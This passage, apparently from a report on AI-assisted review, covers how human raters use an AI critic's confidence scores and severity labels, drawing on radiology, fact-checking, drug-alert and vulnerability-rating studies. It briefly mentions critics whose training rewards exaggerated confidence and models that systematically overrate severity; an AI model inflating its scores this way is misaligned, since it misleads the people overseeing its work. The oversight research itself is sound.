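Experts can also fail to benefit from an AI's probabilities. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 radiologists diagnose patients from chest X-rays. Each radiologist worked with the X-ray alone, with the AI's probabilities for various diseases added, with the patient's clinical history added, and with both added. The researchers compared the radiologists' diagnoses with the combined judgment of five experienced specialists.

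The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. The radiologists moved their own estimates towards its probabilities, but their average accuracy did not improve. The AI's help made them more accurate when it was highly confident and less accurate when it was uncertain. It also helped radiologists who were unsure of their own judgment and reduced the accuracy of those who were confident. The clinical history did make them more accurate, so they had useful information that the AI lacked.

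The researchers tried to explain this by modelling how the radiologists combined the AI's probability with their own impression. In the model that fit best, radiologists gave the AI's probability too little weight and mistakenly treated it as independent of their own impression, even though both came partly from the same X-ray.

In this model, giving the AI too little weight can't by itself make its help harmful, because a rater who moves only part of the way towards a better estimate still benefits. Raters can do worse with the AI's help if they treat their own opinion and the AI's as independent, because they then count any evidence the two share twice.

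The same thing could happen with a flag. Suppose half of a critic's flags are real, and an odd-looking line of code leads both the critic and the rater to put the chance that a particular flag is real at 80% (odds of 4 to 1). If their evidence were independent, the rater should multiply the odds, giving 16 to 1, or 94%. But both estimates are based on the same line, so the critic's score adds no information and the rater should stay at 80%.

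The difference can change what the rater does. With the earlier loss of 20 and checking cost of 2, the rater should check any flag between 10% and 90%. A rater who is 94% sure would accept this flag unchecked, for a true expected loss of 4 instead of 2. So the rater can skip a worthwhile check even when the critic's score is perfectly calibrated. A short note on what the score is based on would help. "The critic ran the code and it failed" gives the rater new evidence, while "the critic thinks this line looks wrong" may not.

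*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from theory. Whether an AI should assist people or decide for them depends on how much its information overlaps with theirs, whether they account for the overlap, and how capable the AI is.

In the radiology experiment, the best policy was usually to give a case either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who could not see the AI's probabilities. If radiologists had correctly combined those probabilities with their own judgment, the best policy would have given many more cases to radiologists with AI help. Training might therefore make the probabilities more useful, but the researchers did not show that it would.

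*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) found much the same in an online fact-checking experiment. The best policy automated the cases where the AI was confident and gave people the uncertain ones along with the AI's prediction. But showing people the prediction added almost nothing to the benefit of the automation. People also made less effort when they saw a confident prediction, which saves time when the prediction is right but makes reviewers less likely to catch a confident mistake.

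### The rater's own confidence

How people respond to an AI's score depends on how much they trust their own judgment. In the fact-checking experiment just described, people gave the AI's predictions too little weight, more because they overestimated their own information than because they underestimated the AI. In *Why not both?* (2023), people's reliance on a model was related to both its confidence and their own, but the evidence was much stronger for their own.

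In *Are You Really Sure?*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2024) studied this with another income-prediction task. In their first study, 94 people made a prediction, stated their confidence in it, saw the AI's prediction and then gave a final answer. Fifty of them also saw the AI's confidence. The AI was right in six of the ten low-confidence cases, where its confidence averaged 60%, and in nine of the ten high-confidence cases, where it averaged 90%.

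People who saw the AI's confidence over-relied on the AI less and under-relied on it more than people who saw only its prediction, and their overall accuracy was about the same. The scores seem to have made them more cautious about the AI even when it was right.

This finding and the Google DeepMind result, in which raters who saw a verdict and its confidence over-relied on the AI, could both be true if a verdict makes people rely on the AI too much and a score corrects this only slightly. Ma and colleagues compared people who saw a prediction with and without its confidence. The Google DeepMind researchers compared people who saw a verdict and its confidence with people who had no AI. The small difference between the two fullest fact-checking displays also fits this explanation.

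Confidence scores can also change which kinds of mistakes raters make without changing their overall accuracy. Raters might accept fewer spurious flags but dismiss more real ones, which could be better when the flags are minor and worse when they concern private files.

People whose confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy also made more mistakes with the AI. This doesn't prove that poor self-knowledge caused the mistakes. The researchers counted a wrong final answer as over-reliance whenever it matched a wrong AI prediction, even if the person had already chosen that answer. Someone who was just bad at the task could therefore score badly on both measures.

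A second study tested three ways to help people judge their own accuracy without an AI. Some participants had to think of reasons their answer could be wrong, some bet small amounts on their answers, and some did a practice session that showed how their confidence compared with their results. All three groups became more accurate than a group without help. Only the counter-arguments and the practice session improved the match between confidence and accuracy, and people found the counter-arguments more demanding.

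In a third study, 117 people worked with an AI that displayed its confidence, and about half of them did the practice session first. When they disagreed with the AI, people who had practised were more likely than the others to follow whichever side was more confident. They also under-relied on the AI less and gave more accurate final answers, but they did not over-rely on it significantly less.

Little of this gain came from the AI. The practised group's first answers were already 78% correct, compared with 75% for the AI, and their final answers were not significantly better. The practice session may have helped mainly by teaching people to predict incomes.

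Following the more confident side can also mislead raters. The practised group made more errors than the others when the AI was wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence. Such cases are unavoidable even with perfect calibration, since one in ten flags marked 90% is spurious. They should be less common than cases where the score points the right way, so the habit helps on average, but it doesn't protect raters from the critic's most confident mistakes.

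A company could adapt the practice session for raters by having them judge flags that experts have already checked, then showing them how often they were right at each level of confidence. This takes time, but it would teach raters how reliable their own judgment is, which a critic's score can't measure.

### Choosing which flags to check

In most of these experiments, people judged one case at a time, so the results provide little evidence on whether scores help raters choose what to check, which is a main reason for scoring flags. Graded alarms have a similar purpose. An ordinary alarm is either on or off, while a graded one indicates whether danger is possible or probable, so an operator busy with something else can decide whether to stop and investigate.

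The sample of 100 flags from earlier shows how much this could be worth. After correction, 40 of the flags have an 80% chance of being real, 40 have a 40% chance and 20 have a 10% chance. Suppose a wrong decision loses 10 minutes and the rater has time to check only 40 flags. A rater who can't tell the flags apart knows only that half are real, so each unchecked flag has an expected loss of 5 minutes. Here are the expected losses from the 60 unchecked flags:

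| What the rater does | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Has no scores and checks 40 flags at random | 300 minutes |
| Checks 40 flags at random and uses the scores to accept or reject the rest | 156 minutes |
| Checks the 40 flags marked 40% and uses the scores to accept or reject the rest | 100 minutes |

The time spent checking is the same in all three rows. Most of the saving comes from better decisions about unchecked flags, and the rest from checking the right ones. The saving would be smaller in practice, because raters can often tell a plausible flag from a silly one by reading it. The saving also depends on raters leaving the flags marked 80% unchecked and checking those marked 40%, which may feel wrong to someone whose job is to find real flaws.

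## What raters do when scores are wrong or uniformly high

Scores save raters time only if they are roughly correct and separate real flags from spurious ones. A critic's scores can lack either property, sometimes because its training rewarded exaggeration. *Overconfident* scores are higher than the share of flags that are real, and *underconfident* scores are lower. *Uniform* scores are the same or nearly the same for every flag. Their average may be too high, too low or correct.

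Suppose a critic raises 100 flags, of which 60 are real. If it gives every flag 95% confidence, the Brier score is 0.6 × 0.05² + 0.4 × 0.95² = 0.3625. If it gives every flag 60%, the Brier score falls to 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24 and the calibration is perfect. But the resolution is zero in both cases, so the rater can't use the confidence scores to decide which flags to doubt.

The accept, reject or check rule shows what this costs. With the earlier loss of 10 minutes and checking cost of 2, a rater who believes the scores should check only flags between 20% and 80%:

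| Scores on the 100 flags | Brier score | What the rater does | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% on all | 0.3625 | Accepts all | 400 minutes |
| 15% on all | 0.4425 | Rejects all | 600 minutes |
| 60% on all | 0.24 | Checks all | 200 minutes |
| 90% on 50 flags and 30% on the other 50, both correct | 0.15 | Accepts the first 50 and checks the others | 150 minutes |

The uniform 60% is much better than the uniform 95% because it prompts the rater to check. But unlike the scores in the last row, it doesn't help a rater who doesn't have time to check everything.

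Overconfident scores can still be informative. If the critic marked the two groups in the last row 99% and 85%, a rater who believed these numbers would accept everything and lose 400 minutes. A rater who learned how often flags with each score were real could cut the loss back to 150 minutes. If every flag were marked 95%, the rater could learn from experience only that 60% of the flags are real.

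### How wrong scores change decisions

People may not notice when confidence scores are miscalibrated. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked people whether photos showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. Participants gave an answer, saw an AI's answer with a confidence score as a percentage, and then gave a final answer. The AI was right 70% of the time, and people working alone were right 65.1%. The AI's confidence scores averaged 60% for one group, 70% for another and 80% for a third, with each score within 15 points of its group's average.

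The 126 participants in the first experiment practised on ten photos, said whether they thought the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, and then judged 30 more photos. They never learned the right answers. Only 26% of those with the overconfident AI and 29% of those with the underconfident AI recognized the miscalibration, slightly below the 33% expected from random guessing among the three options. Most participants in both groups thought the AI was well calibrated, and they reported similar trust in it to the group whose AI was well calibrated.

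The researchers measured reliance in three ways. The *adoption rate* is how often participants switched to the AI's answer, the *misuse rate* is how often they switched to a wrong AI answer, and the *disuse rate* is how often they did not switch to a right one. The published definitions don't make clear which photos each rate is calculated over. The figures are consistent if adoption covers only photos on which the participant and the AI first disagreed, misuse covers all photos the AI got wrong, and disuse covers all photos it got right. If so, disuse includes people who had the right answer from the start, so a rate above 70% is less alarming than it sounds.

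The table also includes a second experiment, in which another 126 people received help in judging the AI's confidence:

| AI's confidence | Adoption | Misuse | Disuse | Gain in accuracy from the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too low, no help | 40.5% | 29.6% | 83.3% | 6.5 points |
| Correct on average, no help | 57.0% | 28.2% | 73.0% | 11.9 points |
| Too high, no help | 69.6% | 41.3% | 73.2% | 7.2 points |
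| Too low, with help | 44.9% | 32.1% | 80.3% | 7.0 points |
| Correct on average, with help | 58.8% | 29.1% | 72.7% | 12.5 points |
| Too high, with help | 46.1% | 31.6% | 80.4% | 8.0 points |

Without help, overconfidence raised adoption from 57.0% to 69.6% and misuse from 28.2% to 41.3%. It led participants to accept more of the AI's wrong answers but not more of its right ones. On the nine photos the AI got wrong, they switched to its answer about 3.7 times instead of 2.5. On the 21 it got right, they switched about 5.6 times instead of 5.7. When the AI was underconfident, they switched to a right answer only about 3.5 times.

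Scores that were generally too high or too low reduced the benefit of the AI by about 5 percentage points, although its answers were equally accurate in every group. Li and colleagues defined calibration by the average score alone, so their experiment didn't test how well the scores separated right answers from wrong ones.

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (2026), Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues had 184 people solve 20 logic puzzles, answering each one before and after seeing advice from a simulated AI that was right half the time. The AI expressed high, medium or low confidence in words. Its advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points when it was confident in a right answer or doubtful about a wrong one, but by only 2 points when it was doubtful about a right answer or confident in a wrong one. The researchers call these cases "calibrated" and "miscalibrated", but even a perfectly calibrated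 AI is sometimes confident and wrong, so their result is better evidence of how a misleading score affects one decision than of what happens when a whole set of scores is miscalibrated.

### Telling people that the scores are wrong

Before the practice photos, participants in Li and colleagues' second experiment read a statement saying whether the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. They also learned whether each practice answer was right and, at the end of practice, how accurate they and the AI had been. They then judged 30 photos without feedback, as in the first experiment.

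With this help, 74% of people with the overconfident AI and 76% of those with the underconfident one now recognized the problem. With the overconfident AI, misuse fell from 41.3% to 31.6%, but disuse rose from 73.2% to 80.4%, and the gain in accuracy was 8.0 points, which is not significantly different from 7.2. With the underconfident AI, no measure of reliance or accuracy changed significantly, even though people told that an AI is underconfident should rely on it more.

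Lower trust therefore did not improve decisions overall. Participants had good reason to distrust the overconfident AI's scores, but their trust in its answers also fell, from 5.2 to 4.4 on a seven-point scale, even though the answers were as accurate as before. They rejected some right answers along with some wrong ones.

The wording of the warning may have contributed. It gave the example of an AI that claims 90% confidence but is right 70% of the time, a gap of 20 points, while the real gap was 10. Participants received both the warning and the feedback, so the experiment can't show which caused the change. The comparison is also between two separate experiments, so it is less reliable than one between randomly assigned groups.

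Li and colleagues still favour telling people about miscalibration, as long as something also restores their trust in the answers. If a critic's scores came with a warning that they "tend to be too high", every rater would have to guess how much to correct them. A company that has checked enough flags to know how overconfident its critic is can usually rescale the scores before displaying them.

### Learning to discount a score

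People can learn to correct for wrong scores if they see whether the AI was right. Li and Steyvers (2026) tested this in *Learning to Trust* with 200 people and a simulated AI that was right half the time. In each of 50 rounds, participants saw a one-second animation of coloured dots, then the AI's claim about which colour had the most dots and its confidence. They judged whether the AI was right and immediately learned the answer. Each colour actually had the same number of dots, so the confidence score was the only useful clue.

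Participants shown overconfident scores improved from 55% accuracy in the first ten rounds to 87% in the last ten. They accepted 62% of the AI's wrong answers early on and 19% by the end. Participants shown underconfident scores improved from 62% accuracy to 88%. Both groups ended about as accurate as a group whose scores were neither too high nor too low (86%).

A fourth group saw reversed scores, which were higher when the AI was wrong. Their accuracy rose from 42% to 69%. The researchers counted participants as having learned the pattern if they got more than 60% of the last 20 rounds right. By that standard, 44% of this group still failed, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. Critics may also give reversed scores, since some of the small models discussed earlier were on average more confident when they were wrong.

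Li and Steyvers describe the learning with two numbers. If *c* is the displayed confidence and *v* is the chance that the person gives the AI of being right, then

ln(*v* / (1 − *v*)) = *b* + *w* × ln(*c* / (1 − *c*)).

Here *b* is the person's general trust in the AI and *w* is how strongly they respond to differences between scores. Someone with *b* = 0 and *w* = 1 takes the scores at face value. In the overconfident group, *b* fell from 0.62 to −1.9, so participants who had treated a score of 50% as 65% came to treat it as about 13%. They also became more sensitive to differences between scores, as *w* rose to between 2.7 and 2.9.

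After each round, the model updates trust by

new *b* = old *b* + learning rate × (outcome − *v*),

where the outcome is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, and it updates *w* in a similar way. A person who gives the AI a 90% chance and learns that it was wrong has an error of −0.9 and loses a lot of trust. If they expected only a 20% chance, the error is −0.2 and they lose little. The model is a simplification, but it predicted 75% of participants' decisions.

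These conditions made it unusually easy to learn how to correct the scores. Someone who knew how the scores worked could have been right 97% of the time, so participants mainly had to learn a new cutoff, which for the overconfident AI was near 75% instead of 50%. The scores for a critic's real and spurious flags are likely to overlap much more, which would make the right correction harder to learn. Participants also had no opinions of their own to combine with the score.

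### Trust after confident errors

Learned distrust becomes a problem if the AI improves. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) studied this with a betting game. Participants saw 60 questions, each with a simulated AI's answer and its confidence in that answer. They decided whether the AI was right, bet up to 10 cents on that decision, and then learned the outcome. The questions had fictional premises, so nobody could look up the answers.

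For most questions, the AI was right 70% of the time and more confident when it was right. One group saw only these questions. Another saw ten of them, then five wrong answers with confidence of 70% to 100%, then 45 more of the usual kind. The five confident errors reduced the average bet from 7 cents to 5, and the share of correct decisions from 89% to 78%. A third group saw five right answers with confidence of 10% to 40% in place of the five errors. This also reduced bets, but by less.

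Dhuliawala and colleagues then varied the number of confident errors. The table separates the questions that followed, up to the 40th, from the last 20:

| Confident errors | Average bet, up to question 40 | Average bet, last 20 | Correct decisions, up to question 40 | Correct decisions, last 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6 cents | 6.8 cents | 92% | 92% |
| 1 | 6.2 cents | 6.4 cents | 87% | 88% |
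| 3 | 5.9 cents | 5.9 cents | 84% | 82% |
| 5 | 5.4 cents | 5.3 cents | 86% | 90% |
| 7 | 5.5 cents | 5.5 cents | 80% | 86% |
| 9 | 5.6 cents | 5.8 cents | 72% | 84% |

The drop in bets after a single error was not statistically significant, but the drops after three or more errors were. After five errors, bets showed no recovery by the end of the game. Decisions did recover, particularly after nine errors, so participants seem to have relearned how to use the scores before they were willing to bet much on them. Participants could bet that the AI was wrong as well as that it was right, so the bets measure trust in the score more than trust in the AI's answers.

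Distrust also spread to other kinds of question. In another experiment, the AI made confident errors either only on mathematics or only on trivia. Bets fell by about 0.9 cents on the affected subject and by about 0.5 cents on the other. Repeated confident but false security flags might likewise make raters neglect a critic's correct flags about factual errors.

The results of the two experiments are compatible. Li and Steyvers' AI stayed overconfident, so the participants who discounted its scores were right to do so. In the betting game, the AI's scores became useful again, but people stayed cautious and lost money as a result. A company that corrects an overconfident critic should therefore expect raters to discount the new scores for a while. Raters may do the same if they discover that a critic's confidence was deliberately exaggerated.

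### Raters who never learn the truth

Raters can learn in these ways only if they find out whether the AI was right. In Li and Steyvers' model, a rater who never sees the outcome has no error to learn from, so *b* and *w* stay at their starting values. Contractors who grade chatbot answers are more likely to miss the outcome than engineers, who can often run the code.

Raters without feedback can compare the critic's judgments with their own, but this can make an underconfident critic seem overconfident. In the city experiment, the AI was right 70% of the time, and people working alone were right 65.1% of the time. If their errors were independent and spread evenly over the wrong answers, they would have agreed on about 51% of the photos. A participant who used agreement to measure the AI's accuracy would have thought even the AI with an average confidence of 60% was overconfident, although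 it was underconfident.

A rater's own confidence may not be an independent check either. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) found that people's confidence in themselves moved towards the confidence the AI expressed. If raters respond to flags the same way, a critic that gives every flag 95% confidence could make them surer of their own verdicts without any new evidence.

Raters usually learn whether a flag was right only if they check it. A rater who starts dismissing flags after the critic makes several confident errors therefore misses evidence of whether it has improved. In the betting game, participants saw every outcome, however little they had bet, and their trust still recovered slowly. Expert verdicts on a random sample of flags, including dismissed ones, would give raters the missing information.

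### When every flaw has a high severity label

A critic can also label nearly every flaw critical. Suppose it raises 100 flags, each with a 40% chance of being real, and checking one takes 2 minutes. Ten concern flaws where a wrong decision loses 20 minutes, and the other 90 concern flaws where it loses 1 minute. This is the expected loss under three conditions:

| Severity labels | What the rater does | Expected loss |
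|---|---|---|
| Correct | Checks the ten critical flags and rejects the rest | 56 minutes |
| All critical, and the rater believes them | Checks all 100 | 200 minutes |
| All critical, and the rater ignores them | Rejects all 100 | 116 minutes |

A rater who can't tell the flags apart does better to ignore the labels than to believe them, because the average flag isn't worth checking. But a rater who ignores them also rejects all of the roughly four real critical flaws. Raters in this example don't get tired or annoyed, so the whole increase in loss comes from the missing information.

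### Drug alerts with and without severity tiers

Hospitals have long dealt with this problem. When a doctor orders a drug that may interact badly with another, the ordering software displays an alert, and the doctor can change the order or, in most cases, override the alert. *Tiering* means sorting these alerts into severity levels and displaying each level differently.

In *Tiering Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts by Severity Increases Compliance Rates*, Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues (2009) analysed 71,350 alerts from two hospital sites, only one of which tiered alerts by severity. The tiered site did not let doctors override the most serious alerts. For less serious ones, doctors had to change the order or give a reason for overriding, and the least serious appeared only as information. Doctors complied with 29% of alerts at the tiered site and 10% at the other.

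For the most serious alerts, compliance was 100% at the tiered site and 34% at the other. The 100% doesn't reflect doctors' judgment, because the software left them no choice. A similar rule for raters, such as an automatic low grade whenever the critic reports a critical flaw, would produce perfect compliance even with spurious flags. The most serious alerts made up only 0.2% of the total, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *Patient Safety Tip of the Week*, so they can't account for the overall difference between the sites.

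The middle level is more informative. According to a co-author's slide, *Tiered Inpatient DDI Acceptance Rates*, doctors accepted 29% of these alerts at the tiered site and 11% at the other site. The slide attributes the difference to less fatigue, since the tiered site interrupted doctors less often. But doctors there could also see that an alert belonged to the middle level and not the lowest. The sites differed in both labels and number of interruptions, and may have differed in other ways.

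Other studies suggest that labels alone have a limited effect. Patient Safety Solutions contrasts Paterno and colleagues' result with a study of outpatient prescriptions, in which clinicians were only slightly more likely to accept high-severity alerts than moderate or low ones. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013) reported that primary care doctors overrode 60.2% of middle-level alerts between 2009 and 2011. These doctors accepted a larger share than the hospital doctors did, but the settings are too different to show why.

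A top severity label can also lose its meaning through overuse. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* (2022) covers 38,409 alerts that a teaching hospital's software labeled "very severe" between 2019 and 2021. Doctors overrode 88.2% of them. The combination of two kinds of blood thinner triggered almost half of the alerts. The false alarms occurred partly because the software looked for interactions over too long a period and ignored patients' test results.

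Despite these results, an expert panel called tiering one of the most important ways to reduce overriding. *Criteria for assessing high-priority drug-drug interactions for clinical decision support*, which reports the panel's views, finds no agreement on how many levels there should be.

### False alarms and fatigue

High override rates don't prove that doctors have stopped paying attention. In the teaching hospital, pharmacists recommended a change in only 3.2% of the overrides they reviewed. In *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients* (2022), only one alert in 11 justified medical action before the patient's next regular visit. In many of the other cases, doctors were already dealing with the problem or the alert wasn't relevant.

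When few alerts are real, raters who dismiss them unread may be responding sensibly to poor information. Suppose a flag has a 1 in 11 chance of being real, a wrong decision means a loss of 20, and checking means a loss of 2. Rejecting the flag unchecked has an expected loss of 20/11, or about 1.8, so even this severe flag isn't quite worth checking. If the critic could split such flags into a group with a 30% chance of being real and a group with a 3% chance, the rater should check the first group and reject the second.

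Fatigue is a different problem, because a tired rater may skip a flag they know is worth checking, or read it too quickly to see the flaw. *Physicians’ responses to computerized drug interaction alerts with password overrides* (Nasuhara, Sakushima and colleagues, 2015) describes the concern that too many alerts lead doctors to override important ones along with unimportant ones. This could happen even if every alert were real and correctly labeled.

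The two problems need different solutions. More accurate scores restore lost information but don't reduce how much the rater has to read. Removing flags does, though the remaining labels are no more accurate. One medical center stopped showing drug interaction alerts of intermediate severity, which reduced the share of drug orders that triggered any alert from 25.6% to 16.0%, according to *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019). A critic could similarly hide its minor flags, but raters would then miss any real flaws among them.

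Researchers would need to vary the labels and the number of flags independently to measure their separate effects. Paterno and colleagues compared only two of the four combinations, few flags with labels and many flags without them.

Fatigue may also be a smaller problem for raters than for doctors, because reading flags is part of a rater's job, whereas alerts interrupt a doctor's other work. In OpenAI's 2022 experiment, labelers found more flaws with eight critiques than with four and took about the same time, so eight was evidently not too many. A critic that raises 40 flags on every answer might still overwhelm raters.

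## Assigning severity labels and checking them against experts

Severity labels help raters only if the critic uses them as an expert would. This is harder to test than confidence, because a careful check can show whether a flagged flaw is real but can't prove that it is "major". The designer therefore has to define the severity levels, have experts apply them to a sample of flags, and compare the experts' labels with the critic's.

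### Defining the levels

A definition works best when it names a consequence. Two people can argue endlessly about whether a flaw is "serious", but they have something definite to discuss if the question is whether it could injure someone. Each level also needs an example to compare new flaws with. Here is how a company might define three levels for flaws in a chatbot's answers:

| Level | What happens if the reader acts on the answer | Example |
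|---|---|---|
| Critical | Injury, or a large loss of money or data | A medicine dose ten times too high |
| Major | The reader gets the main point wrong but can recover | The wrong airport in a travel plan |
| Minor | The reader still gets the main point | A misspelt street name |

The definitions also have to specify how far to follow a flaw's consequences. Someone who goes to the wrong airport could miss a job interview and later lose their home, and almost any flaw becomes critical if the chain of consequences is long enough. The company could count only the direct consequences for an ordinary reader.

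The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the standard scale for software vulnerabilities, splits the severity judgment into eight questions, such as whether an attacker can exploit the flaw over a network, whether a victim has to do something first and how much private data the attack exposes. A fixed formula turns the assessor's answers into a score from 0 to 10. A score of 0.1 to 3.9 is low, 4.0 to 6.9 medium, 7.0 to 8.9 high and 9.0 or more critical. Two assessors who disagree can see which answer caused the difference.

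A critic could answer questions like these and leave the formula to an ordinary program, which avoids some contradictions. In *Predicting CVSS and CWE from CVE Descriptions with Fine-Tuned Small Language Models* (2026), a small model without special training wrote eight answers, a score and a severity label for each vulnerability. The label matched the model's own score in only 37.0% of cases. Calculating the label from the eight answers instead raised the label's accuracy from 20.8% to 43.5%. But scores calculated this way were less accurate than the ones the model wrote itself, so designers should test whether the method helps their critic.

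### Comparing the labels

As in the test of confidence scores, experts should label a random sample of flags without seeing the critic's labels. This comparison should leave out spurious flags, because the critic assigns severity labels on the assumption that the flaw is real. The sample should include flags from every severity level, because flags the critic labeled critical can show only where it overstated severity, not where it understated it.

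Suppose the critic and an expert label the same 100 real flaws. A *confusion matrix* counts every combination of their labels:

| Critic's label | Expert: minor | Expert: major | Expert: critical | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 38 | 0 | 0 | 38 |
| Major | 12 | 22 | 0 | 34 |
| Critical | 0 | 8 | 20 | 28 |
| Total | 50 | 30 | 20 | 100 |

The critic and the expert agree on 80 of the 100 flaws and are never more than one level apart. The critic chose the higher level in all 20 disagreements. If errors were equally likely in both directions, the chance of this would be about one in a million. The critic labels 28 flaws critical and the expert only 20, so 29% of the critic's "critical" labels are too high.

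*Weighted agreement* gives partial credit for near misses. With full credit for the same level, half for one level apart and none for two, the critic scores 0.80 + 0.5 × 0.20 = 0.90. Some of this agreement would arise by chance. If the critic and the expert handed out labels at random, in the proportions shown in the table, their expected score would be 0.566. *Weighted kappa* is the share of the possible improvement over chance that the critic achieves:

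weighted kappa = (0.90 − 0.566) / (1 − 0.566) = 0.77.

A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

Weighted kappa doesn't reveal the bias either. Suppose a second critic also agrees with the expert on 80 flaws, but rates six minor and four major flaws one level too high, and six major and four critical flaws one level too low. This critic has no overall bias, yet its weighted kappa is 0.76, slightly lower than the biased critic's. Testers should count upward and downward disagreements separately. They can also report the average difference in levels, which is +0.20 for the first critic and 0 for the second.

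### Disagreement among experts

Experts' labels are an imperfect standard. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, had 196 CVSS users rate four vulnerabilities each. One of the eight CVSS questions, Scope, is whether an attack can affect anything outside the security authority that governs the vulnerable component. Participants showed almost no agreement on this question, splitting about 60% to 40% on each of the five vulnerabilities the researchers analysed for it.

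People also change their own ratings over time. When 59 of the participants rated the same vulnerabilities again nine months later, 68% of them changed a severity level. If that figure counts everyone who changed at least one of four ratings, a 25% chance of changing each rating would be enough to produce it. Even that rate would make the ratings an unreliable standard for a critic.

Years of experience with CVSS did not predict more correct answers. Participants did better if they knew the official rules or used the documentation while rating, but 30% had never read the documentation. This is only a correlation, but it is a reason to put the definitions and examples on the experts' screens. One participant worked backwards, choosing an arbitrary answer to one question to get the low score that felt right.

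Experts also disagree on simpler judgments. Pereira and colleagues had three expert developers classify 60 AI review comments, for example as identifying the known bug or as making another valid suggestion. Agreement between pairs of developers ranged from 0.48 to 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement.

For *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation*, Thellmann, Stadler and colleagues (2026) had professional translators mark errors in 225 machine-translated passages and label each error major or minor. Of four language models given the same task, GPT-5.2 came closest to the translators, but it matched only 44% of the errors they marked. Testers can compare severity labels only on errors that both the model and the translators marked, so the labels could agree well even if the model missed many errors.

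GPT-5.2's overall score for locating errors averaged 0.55 across nine languages, ranging from 0.34 to 0.78, where 1 is perfect. Each language had only one translator, so the study can't show how much of this variation comes from the model and how much from the translators' habits. So an audit of a critic should have at least two experts label the same flags.

### What to ask of a critic

Disagreement among experts limits how closely a designer can require a critic's severity labels to match theirs. Suppose an expert picks the right level 85% of the time. A perfect critic would then agree with that expert on only 85% of flaws, and a company that required 95% agreement would reject it. If three such experts made independent errors, their majority would be right about 94% of the time, so a perfect critic would agree with the majority on about 94% of flaws. Extra experts help less if they all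 misread the same definition.

A more realistic target is for the critic to agree with experts about as often as they agree with each other. The designer can be stricter about bias, because a critic that rated like one more expert from the same group would choose the higher level in about half of its disagreements with the others. Random disagreement among experts therefore can't explain a critic that almost always chooses the higher level.

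### How language models misjudge severity

Several comparisons with human ratings have found this upward bias. *Narratives Mislead* (Feng, Li and Zhang, 2026) tested eight models on 240 reports from a bug bounty platform, where outside researchers report vulnerabilities for a reward. It compared the models' severity levels with the CVSS ratings that the researcher and the software's vendor had agreed on. The best result matched 49.6% of the agreed levels, while always answering "medium" would have matched 39.2%. Every combination of model and prompt overrated at least 45% of the reports. When the prompt included a worked example, no model rated more than one of the 25 low-severity reports as low.

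Most of these models are old, and GPT-4o was among the best, but the explanation Feng and colleagues offer could apply to newer ones. A single plausible route to serious damage can justify a high rating, while a low rating requires ruling out every such route, which reports rarely do. When information was missing, the models tended to assume the worst.

They also treated possible harm as actual harm. One report described a flaw that let attackers overwrite files, and mentioned that attackers could use it to plant login keys. The agreed rating was no loss of confidentiality, because the flaw itself did not expose any data. Every model that gave a usable answer rated the loss of confidentiality as high.

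Feng and colleagues then gave four reports to newer models. One report described a website that let users change their email address without entering a password. Claude Opus 5.5 reasoned that an attacker could then reset the password and take over the account, and scored the flaw 6.1. It lowered the score to 4.2 when given a version of the report that separated the demonstrated effect from the reporter's claims.

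The US government's National Vulnerability Database scored the flaw 3.5 (low), while the bug bounty platform scored it 8.1 (high), and it is hard to say which is right. The two sources also disagreed on the scores of two of the other three flaws. An account takeover seems a realistic consequence of this flaw, so much of the disagreement is about how far to follow the consequences, which the definitions should have specified.

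Models do better on some versions of the task. *VLAI* (2025) describes a classifier trained to predict severity from short descriptions of vulnerabilities. It matched the official level assigned later about 85% of the time, and when it was wrong, it was usually off by one level, often too high. The bug bounty test involved different descriptions and training, so the two results don't show which approach is better.

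A second AI model is a poor substitute for human experts in an audit. *From Description to Score* (Jafarikhah, Thompson and colleagues, 2025) compared several language models on more than 31,000 vulnerabilities and found that they tended to misclassify many of the same ones. Combining their answers improved the results only slightly.

### Claude's ratings of real vulnerabilities

Anthropic used its model Claude Mythos Preview to search open-source software for vulnerabilities, then paid security professionals to check the findings. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, April 2026) reports on 198 manually reviewed findings. The reviewers agreed with Claude's severity level exactly in 89% of cases and within one level in 98%.

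Anthropic sent human reviewers only the findings it considered most severe, so these were not a random sample. *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, a post on the blog Schneier on Security, called the published successes a "highlight reel" and pointed out that the public didn't know how often the model had wrongly flagged code.

Anthropic (2026) now publishes the full confusion matrix on a dashboard, which covers Mythos Preview and other Claude models. On November 2, 2026, it included 1,868 findings that outside firms had reviewed:

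| Claude's rating | Firm: critical | Firm: high | Firm: medium | Firm: low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 170 | 110 | 8 | 14 |
| High | 14 | 1,079 | 23 | 12 |
| Medium | 2 | 33 | 367 | 2 |
| Low | 3 | 0 | 4 | 27 |

Claude's severity labels matched the experts' exactly 88.0% of the time and were within one level 97.9% of the time. The second figure is weak evidence of accuracy, because most findings were high severity and a program that rated everything "high" would be within one level 97.1% of the time. That program would match the experts exactly only 65.4% of the time, so Claude's labels did carry information.

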